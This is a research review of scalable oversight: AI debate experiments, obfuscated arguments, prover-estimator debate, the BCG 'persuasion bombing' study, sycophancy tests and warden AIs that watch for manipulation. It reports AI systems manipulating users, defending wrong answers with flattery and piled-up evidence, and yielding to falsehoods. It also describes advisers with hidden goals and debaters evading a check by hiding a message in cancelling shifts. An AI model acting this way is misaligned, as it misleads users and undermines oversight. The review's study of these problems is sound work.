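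Holland and colleagues propose letting B also challenge a pattern of small shifts in the same direction over the last W steps. This check can detect a steady shift of 1/(d√W), so a window of 256 steps would catch the largest shift that their first theorem shows can escape the step-by-step check. A debater making that shift would win at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater defending a correct answer would still win at least 60% of the time. However, the verifier has to do more work, and a debater could evade the check by alternating the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern, so that they cancel out over the window but still carry the message.

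## Experiments in which a judge also hears an opposing AI

Someone who can't see what is wrong with the argument about jet fuel might see it immediately if a second AI replied that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees. They would no longer have to find the missing fact, only decide whether to believe it and whether it matters. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether people judge answers better when they hear both sides.

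### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each AI for exposing the other's mistakes.

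In one example, two AIs called Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The judge therefore hears only one line of argument about the two destinations. This is enough if both AIs argue well, but a judge who hears a weak objection can't tell whether a stronger one exists.

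A debate can also settle questions that would take the judge too long to check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a trillion, and Bob disputes the figure. Alice then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 40 halvings only one number is left, which the judge can check for primality.

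The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", the opposite of Brandolini's remark that nonsense takes more effort to refute than to produce. Irving and colleagues say that whether their claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical study, describes debates in which misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

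Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it for a few rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, although an ordinary chatbot should be wrong less often.

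### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 507 human judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side. The questions came from ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

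Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who believes that humans never built reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second, which is false. The researchers aimed for a sample in which about half the people held the correct general belief.

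One group then read a finished debate in which two copies of Claude each had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group chatted for three rounds with a single copy that defended either the true or the false statement. Afterwards everyone chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

| What people did between their two answers | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
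| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with other people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with two AIs) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Of the 92 people who read the debate, 19 switched to the right statement and 4 to the wrong one. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. But average confidence rose more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

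The starting scores are low partly by design. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to sound plausible and recruited many people whose general belief pointed to the false statement. In the group of 92, these people were right 20% of the time at the start, and those with the right general belief only 62%, which puts the average below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This left a lot of room to improve. Even after the debate, people who had started with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time.

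The samples are also small. A final score of 57.6% among 92 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the debate clearly improved their answers but may have left them no better than someone flipping a coin. They finished 8.9 points above the consultancy group, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.576 × 0.424 / 92 + 0.488 × 0.512 / 80) ≈ 7.6 points

so the two final scores could differ by chance. The size of the change is better evidence for debate, though the groups started ten points apart. The comparison also mixes two differences, because the consultancy group had a live chat and the debate group read a transcript.

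With the other two groups that read debates included, the share of people who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 324 people, 58 switched to the right statement and 25 to the wrong one. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline gain of 16, but it is much less likely to be due to chance, and the final share is above 50%.

The debates may have been easier to judge than many real disputes. In one of them, the AI defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent insisted that the United States couldn't have banned something that didn't work. A reader who had heard of Concorde could decide from that fact alone. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something more general, by giving another 89 people a debate and then asking about a different part of the same topic. Their score of 58.4% was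 close to that of the main debate group, but it wasn't reliably above chance.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then took the majority of the answers each group's members had already given individually. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the after-debate figure to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

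Simple arithmetic can explain most of the benefit of voting. If three people each have a probability q of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

3q² − 2q³

This is about 0.65 when q is 0.6 and about 0.35 when q is 0.4, so voting lowers accuracy if most people are wrong. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 44% of the time in groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86% in the other groups.

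Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. After reading the debates, 127 people spent three to ten minutes in small-group chat rooms with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people talked with two AIs that took opposite sides, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

People were more accurate after a debate when they were very confident. In the judgments that Carro and colleagues used to study this, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident. Someone who acted only on those would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would need another way to settle the other 72%.

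### Claims people already have views about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, about which people have much stronger opinions than about mirror life. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics to judge claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask questions in both formats.

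A judge's general outlook was rarely enough to judge these claims correctly. Someone who believes masks work, for example, could still be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks filter aerosols as well as surgical masks. Mainstream and sceptical judges therefore started with similar scores. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. Accuracy in consultancies went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

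The consultancy average hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Disagreed | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |

A consultant defending the truth corrected three-quarters of the judges who had been wrong, but one defending a falsehood persuaded half of the judges who had been right to change their answer. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a discrimination of about 21 points.

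These rates also show how much debate's advantage depends on making the consultant wrong half the time. If p is the share of questions on which a consultant is right, and people would treat a more accurate one in the same way, consultancy matches the 70.1% that judges reached with debate when

83.9·p + 37.4·(1 − p) = 70.1

This gives a p of about 0.70. By this estimate, people would do better with a single AI that was right 85% of the time than with these debates. Debate is more useful when there is a real chance that the AI is arguing for something false, or when nobody knows how reliable it is.

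Prior beliefs made more difference with a single consultant. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges sided with it in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Sceptics of the scientific consensus may also be warier of AI. But with only 34 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups were equally accurate after consultancies. The study's other results call for the same caution, because 896 sessions from 68 people provide less information than sessions from 896 different people.

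Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how likely they were to be right. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, in which they questioned a single AI, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

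### Why earlier experiments disagreed

The first experiments found that hearing opposing arguments did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Short quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding a human-written argument for each answer did not. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals and allowed five minutes. People who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who did not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories but did not let the judges see them. When skilled humans did the arguing, judges were right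 in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they heard only one side. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported that making AI debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

The experiments differ mainly in what judges could learn without the arguments. In the 2022 experiments, judges had the story, so reading arguments took time they could have spent searching it. When Michael and colleagues hid the story, the debaters became the judge's only source. Their software also marked verbatim quotations, so a dishonest debater could choose misleading passages but couldn't invent any. Carro's judges had no such guarantee about what Claude wrote, which may be one reason they did worse. They also answered different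 questions and had less practice.

Debaters' skill matters too. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, and judges saw through it 87% of the time, while dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked safer with GPT-4 than it would with a better liar. Even in the human debates, Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the judges' mistakes partly to the honest debater's failure to use important evidence. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

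A debate seems to help most when it gives judges information they lack. Carro and colleagues explain their mixed results with AI judges this way, since the judges already knew many of the answers. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) had also found that when debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see, AI judges did little or no better with a debate than when answering directly.

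### Flaws that nobody can find

In the game about prime numbers, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. A debater can exploit this by building an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a number too large for anyone to factor.

Suppose a quick mathematical test shows that a number is not prime. A dishonest AI picks some value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. The test implies that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest AI can't say which. If it could do so reliably for any X, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. It can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest AI can make the same complaint about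 a long argument that is sound.

A few random checks would probably miss the flaw, as they would a single false claim among many, so the judge usually couldn't tell a flawed argument from a sound one. The judge will accept falsehoods if they trust every argument that passes the checks, and will reject many truths if they reject every argument that might hide a flaw. This problem is harder to fix than the partly true arguments in the steel example, where a better-informed opponent could supply the missing fact.

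The factoring example is a simplification, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on an unsolvable problem. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious cases when they had people debate physics questions, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string would behave. Debaters could break a wrong answer into many reasonable-sounding claims, with no easy way to find the false one except by going through them all. The researchers believed this could be done for every physics question they had been studying. The debates show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often judges would fall for them. In free-form debates the tactic was less clearly useful, because dishonest debaters already had simpler ones, such as changing the subject.

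The researchers had already found remedies for several of those simpler tactics, but not for obfuscated arguments. To stop debaters from later reinterpreting a vague statement, for instance, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. If a debater's claims were all true but misleading together, the opponent could make that the subject of the next round.

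### Making the arguer defend the odds

One later design avoids the problem by having the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither AI can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover won't be able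 to show that any particular probability is too low.

Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a large program may still know where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The programmer then has to provide enough tests to convince the reviewer, even if no single test would.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its smaller claims change slightly. A long chain of necessary steps isn't stable. If 100 independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be true, the chain has a 90% chance of holding, but at 99% each the chance falls to 37%. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable.

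The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to keep out obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because people's judgments are too imprecise to support a conclusion that depends on the difference between 99% and 99.9%. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which they corrected by changing the definition of stability. The proof also assumes that people correctly answer the small questions at the end of a debate, but Carro's judges were wrong about four times in ten even though they only had to choose between two short statements.

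## Observation and surveys of people checking AI at work and in study

Most judges in the debate experiments knew little about their topics, and many could not look anything up. Professionals who check an AI's work usually know the field and have the source documents. Some researchers have read these professionals' chat logs, and others have asked people how they decide what to accept. This evidence is closer to everyday use than the experiments are, but it rarely includes a comparison group, so it is harder to tell what the AI caused.

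### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 for a business exercise. The consultants used financial data and interview notes about a fictitious company to recommend one of its clothing brands for investment. The researchers tracked 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output and logged every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. According to a summary by State of AI, the consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and argued for alternatives.

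GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps. It first added statistics and other information supporting its original recommendation. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

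The published fragments suggest how such an exchange might go. A consultant writes that the figures don't support the brand GPT-4 has picked. GPT-4 agrees, apologises for what it calls a minor error, and praises the consultant's eye for detail. It then produces a table comparing the brands, adds unrequested remarks about the wider economy, and recommends the same brand again. The reply reads like a correction, but it gives the consultant a table and an economic argument to check as well as the original figures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, warns that so much unrequested material could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgment.

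Published accounts give different sample sizes. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. The 72 are probably the roughly 30% of that group who challenged the model. The others may have accepted its analysis, which would fit the experiments in which people argued less with a supposed AI, or they may have checked it against the documents without telling the chatbot. It is also unclear whose prompts the researchers counted. The 4,339 prompts average about 60 per person if they all came from the 72, which is a lot for one exercise, and a more plausible 18 if they came from all 244.

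*Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in AI use, reports 132 validation attempts. If that figure is right, most of the 72 consultants can't have gone through all three steps. Each made at least one attempt, which leaves 60 more attempts, and anyone who made three attempts accounts for two of those 60. So at most 30 consultants could have challenged the model three times, unless the researchers counted several messages as one attempt.

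### What the transcripts can show

According to State of AI, the researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics into 14 types and grouped them under credibility, logic and emotion, Aristotle's three means of persuasion. An apology counted as an appeal to credibility, a comparison of figures as an appeal to logic, and agreement with the user as an appeal to emotion. But a model that honestly corrected a mistake might also apologise, show its calculations and tell the user they were right, so the tactics are worrying only if the model used them to defend a wrong conclusion.

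Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, isn't sure that the exercise had a correct answer, and points out that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor. However, BCG consultants and GPT-4 both graded the participants' recommendations as correct or incorrect, and they agreed in more than 95% of cases. This agreement makes the scoring reliable, but it doesn't prove that the official answer was the only defensible one.

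The study also had no comparison group. To show that challenges cause escalation, the researchers would need to compare GPT-4's replies to challenges with its replies to ordinary follow-up questions. They would also need cases where the model was right and the consultant's objection was wrong, because adding evidence is then the appropriate response. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

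The transcripts also don't show how often GPT-4 changed anyone's mind. Lifshitz reports in *Future of Work* that consultants who used AI to analyse the brands did worse than those who didn't, although evaluators found the AI users' answers more persuasive. This is evidence that the AI misled people, but not that the escalation did, because a consultant who copied GPT-4's first recommendation without question would have made the same mistake. The persuasion-bombing study supports the conclusion that asking GPT-4 to justify itself was an unreliable way to find its errors. This is narrower than the claim that Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, makes to Walsh, that the whole practice of having a human review AI output is "compromised".

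### Models that give way

Researchers have more often worried about the opposite fault, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith compare the BCG results with Anthropic research, which found that AI assistants can favour answers that match a user's views over more truthful ones. People sometimes rated such answers higher, so training on those ratings could encourage sycophancy. They also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour in personal conflicts substantially more often than humans did.

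A more specific failure is agreeing with a false claim. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a press release, describes a test of seven models, all now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Inc. Russia gives more of the figures. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "cheese is green" and "coffee stunts growth", and repeated each one up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 at first and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Over the whole test it agreed in 12.3% of its replies, the most of any model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 0.08%.

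Some models went back and forth, accepting a statement, then rejecting it, then accepting it again. A user who stopped at the wrong moment would have come away with the wrong answer. The models also did somewhat worse on the less clear-cut statements, which made up 18% of the list but 23.4% of the agreements. That makes agreement about 1.4 times as likely for these statements as for the others:

(23.4 / 18) / (76.6 / 82) ≈ 1.4

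In another part of the test, the researchers argued for the false statements instead of repeating them, using 33 prompts that ranged from calm disagreement to insults. Most models agreed less often than they had under repetition. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%, and GPT-4o's was 0.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but the model often replied sarcastically, so it wasn't always clear whether it had agreed. The press release's headline claim that generative AI "succumbs" to pressure and argument fits GPT-3.5 under repetition much better than it fits most of the models under argument.

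*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested somewhat newer models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected all eleven myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. But the researchers did not keep arguing with the models, and vaccine myths are so widely documented that their training data probably included many rebuttals. The models' answers to believers were harder to read, which could make a correct rebuttal less useful to the people who most need it.

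### What a user can learn from the reply

When a user objects to a model's answer, the model may keep the answer or give it up. By the odds formula, this choice is evidence of whether the answer was right only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. If it keeps 90% of both, or gives up half of both, the user learns nothing. But if it keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, keeping an answer triples the odds that it is right. Giving it up divides those odds by seven, because the model gives up 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones.

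Neither study measured both rates. The BCG transcripts show GPT-4 keeping an answer that the graders considered wrong. The Arizona test mainly shows how well models stick to the truth. It also gives limited evidence about how they correct mistakes, because the researchers asked the models to reconsider false statements they had agreed with. GPT-4o and three other models corrected all of these errors, and GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted falsehoods best, corrected none of its four, but four cases are far too few to judge it by. GPT-4o's response to a challenge could therefore be quite informative for statements as plainly false as "cheese is green", but few users would need its help with those.

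*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a better design for harder questions. The researchers wrote messages that pushed a model towards either the correct answer to a multiple-choice question or a plausible wrong one. Some messages only asserted the answer, while others added one of six kinds of appeal. Each attempt could include up to three messages. This design measures whether a model responds to good corrections while resisting bad ones. A user in the middle of a conversation has no such figures for their question, so the reasons in the model's reply are a better guide than whether it held its position.

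### Persuasive techniques that nobody requested

The BCG consultants had asked GPT-4 for a recommendation, so they could expect it to argue for one. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques when people only want information or advice. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a one-sentence question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered these questions in simulated conversations. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, venting or arguing. In half the 6,000 conversations, the researchers told the answering model to be as persuasive as possible.

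Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 listed techniques. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting something in a particular light) in 34.3%. Among 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and personal testimony.

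These figures are less alarming than they sound. "Logical appeal" includes giving reasons, which is what most people want from an adviser, and a long, structured answer has more room for techniques than a short comment. Poungpeth and colleagues also note that a message can use a technique without being persuasive. No real users took part, so the audit can't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind or misled them.

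The labels are also uncertain. Two people labelled a small sample of AI replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.85 overall but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so they evidently found some of the rarer techniques hard to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the audited models, then labelled all the conversations.

In conversations about mental health, the models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% across all topics. Poungpeth and colleagues say this is arguably appropriate but worry that it could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help.

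The user's style mattered much less. Simulated users who argued with the model or corrected it received about as many persuasive techniques as users who asked for facts. This casts some doubt on the idea that challenging a model triggers persuasion, at least in these newer models. But the audit did not track whether a model defended a wrong conclusion, and a simulated objection may be easier to deal with than one from a consultant who has read the accounts.

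Telling the models to persuade raised their use of logical appeals to 77.4% and of framing by 18.4 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. The models that changed political attitudes in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also had instructions to persuade. In an ordinary chat, a model may use many of the same techniques, but it encourages users to think the question through for themselves more often than a model told to persuade.

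### What workers report about their own thinking

Chat logs contain only what people type, so researchers also ask people what they were thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many also said they spent less effort producing material and more verifying information, fitting the AI's output into their own work and overseeing the task.

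These answers may mean that trusting the AI makes people stop checking. Or people who rarely check may never discover the AI's mistakes, and so have no reason to lose confidence. The tasks could also explain the pattern, because people may be more confident in the AI, and think less, when a task is easy and the AI does it well. Thinking less about routine email is often sensible. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure whether the workers accepted anything false.

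### Students who lost track of their own code

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, describe how relying on AI can lead people to rely on it more. They followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester in which teams of four or five designed and built a web application. The course encouraged students to use AI. The researchers ran three surveys and four focus groups and looked for common themes in what the students said and wrote.

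Some students first let the AI make design decisions for their software, then accepted code they could not evaluate. They ended up with a program they had created but did not understand, and saw no way to fix it except to ask the AI again. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". The students said that unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside their control and the expectation that they would use AI all contributed to their reliance on it.

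Others kept their judgment or regained it during the course. They already knew the technologies involved, or noticed that they didn't and learned them. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and started a new chat when it went off track. Students said relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI had helped. But the study had no group without these changes, and students gain experience over a semester, so some might have recovered anyway.

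A student could finish the work without understanding it well. Cassee and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten advanced students had three hours to change an unfamiliar program. ChatGPT enabled some students with only a moderate understanding of the program to complete the task, while comparable students without it did not. The sample was very small, but the result shows why a supervisor who sees only working code could miss the problem that the Victoria students described.

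The multiple-choice survey questions in the Victoria study also failed to show that students were giving up their judgment. The researchers learned this only from written answers and the focus groups. Open questions let people describe things the researchers had not thought to ask about, but they are less useful for estimating how common those things are, because focus group participants hear one another's stories and the researchers decide which remarks belong to the same theme.

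People can usually report what they did, such as whether they opened a source, rewrote a paragraph or asked the chatbot to explain itself, and whether they felt rushed, confused or uneasy. They find it much harder to report how often they accepted something false, since they would probably have rejected it if they had noticed the error. They also can't easily tell deference from agreement, because a person who adopts an AI's conclusion and then finds its reasons convincing will remember having been convinced. In some experiments, access to AI made people more confident in wrong answers, which is another reason not to rely on their own estimates.

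## Tests of ways to help people resist a bad argument

People who have accepted something false usually don't know it, so researchers can't test a remedy just by asking them whether it worked. They have to run experiments, which also provide evidence about why people make these mistakes. If people make fewer mistakes when they have to wait for an AI's answer, they were probably giving the answer too little thought. If telling them what the AI is trying to achieve helps, they probably hadn't considered its purpose.

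A remedy that makes people reject everything the AI says would also look like a complete success in an experiment where the AI is always wrong. Shaw and Nave could rule this out for payment and feedback because they also recorded what people did when the AI was right, but many tests of remedies don't measure responses to correct arguments.

### Answering first, or waiting

Some doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such interruptions cognitive forcing and tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but a quarter of the time it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw its advice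 immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

| Help from the AI | Found the main source when the AI was wrong | Found it on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

The three interruptions worked about equally well. With them, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. This suggests that people followed it partly because they thought too little. But even with the interruptions, they did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

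Overall accuracy barely changed. If x is how often people found the main source when the AI was right, then for those who saw its advice immediately

0.75·x + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56

so x is about 0.72. The same calculation for the interruptions gives 0.67. The interruptions therefore seem to have cost people about 5 points of right advice and saved them from 16 points of wrong advice, raising discrimination from roughly 8 points to 19. With an AI that was right more often, they could have lowered people's overall scores.

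The interruptions also took time: a 30-second wait on each of 13 questions adds six and a half minutes, in a study that averaged 15 minutes. People rated the versions with interruptions as more complex, and those who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Users given a choice may therefore prefer the version that protects them less.

In the prescribing experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first helped mainly when people felt hurried. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of questions that people answered before judging an AI's draft. The 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some were asked what the plan assumed, some how the result would change if a key step were different, and some both. The questions about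 assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Asking both kinds had no clear extra benefit. For the argument about jet fuel and steel, a question about assumptions would direct people to the false one, that steel has to melt before it fails.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports more mixed results from having people work through an AI's advice step by step. This helped mainly on hard tasks where the advice was misleading. It also increased people's trust in the AI, whether or not that trust was warranted.

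Simply slowing a chatbot down looks less promising. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described their reaction had used the time productively, for example to plan their next question. Forty-three thought the AI was "thinking", which sometimes raised their expectations of its answer. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people rated slower agents as less competent and were less willing to talk to them again, and in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. The people looking at meals had a photo to study while they waited, whereas someone waiting for a chatbot may have nothing new to think about. If a slow AI loses influence because it seems incompetent, its good arguments will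 also be less persuasive.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

Xu and colleagues propose adding an AI devil's advocate to the chat but have not tested one. An opposing AI also gives people more to read. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tried an arrangement that is less demanding for the user. A second AI reads the conversation and sends the user a private note only when it suspects manipulation. This second AI can't block or change what the first one writes.

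In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser was honest in two of the four conversations, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two. Half of the participants had a warden. The advisers ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden ran on an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Decision | The manipulative adviser's goal | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
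|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
| Which plan to pitch to a board | The riskier plan | 38 points |
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

Overall, the manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Only the reduction in the hiring task could easily be due to chance.

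The warden also raised false alarms. When an honest adviser discussed a candidate's weaknesses, the warden flagged it for "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate". In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as a sign of manipulation. With a warden, people followed honest advisers' recommendations 8.6 points less often. The fall for manipulative advisers was 35 points, so discrimination between the two improved by about 26 points.

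Whether the warden helps overall depends on how often advisers are honest. If p is the share of honest advisers, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, people make better decisions with a warden when

35.0·(1 − p) > 8.6·p

This holds when p is below about 0.80. If 95% of advisers were honest, the same warden would lower the share of good decisions by about 6 points. However, the 8.6 points come from a small sample, and some of these "mistakes" did little harm. In the file task, people who refused an honest request for a folder usually offered to upload the particular files instead. Giving a manipulative assistant access to every personal file would be much worse.

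Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens of different strengths in thousands of simulated conversations, with a language model playing the user. Manipulative advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. The weaker warden therefore gave most of the protection that the stronger one did. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and the scenarios supplied much of the information needed to spot a bad recommendation, such as both candidates' profiles. A weak warden might do worse against an argument that depends on a fact it lacks, or against a persuader trained to avoid triggering it.

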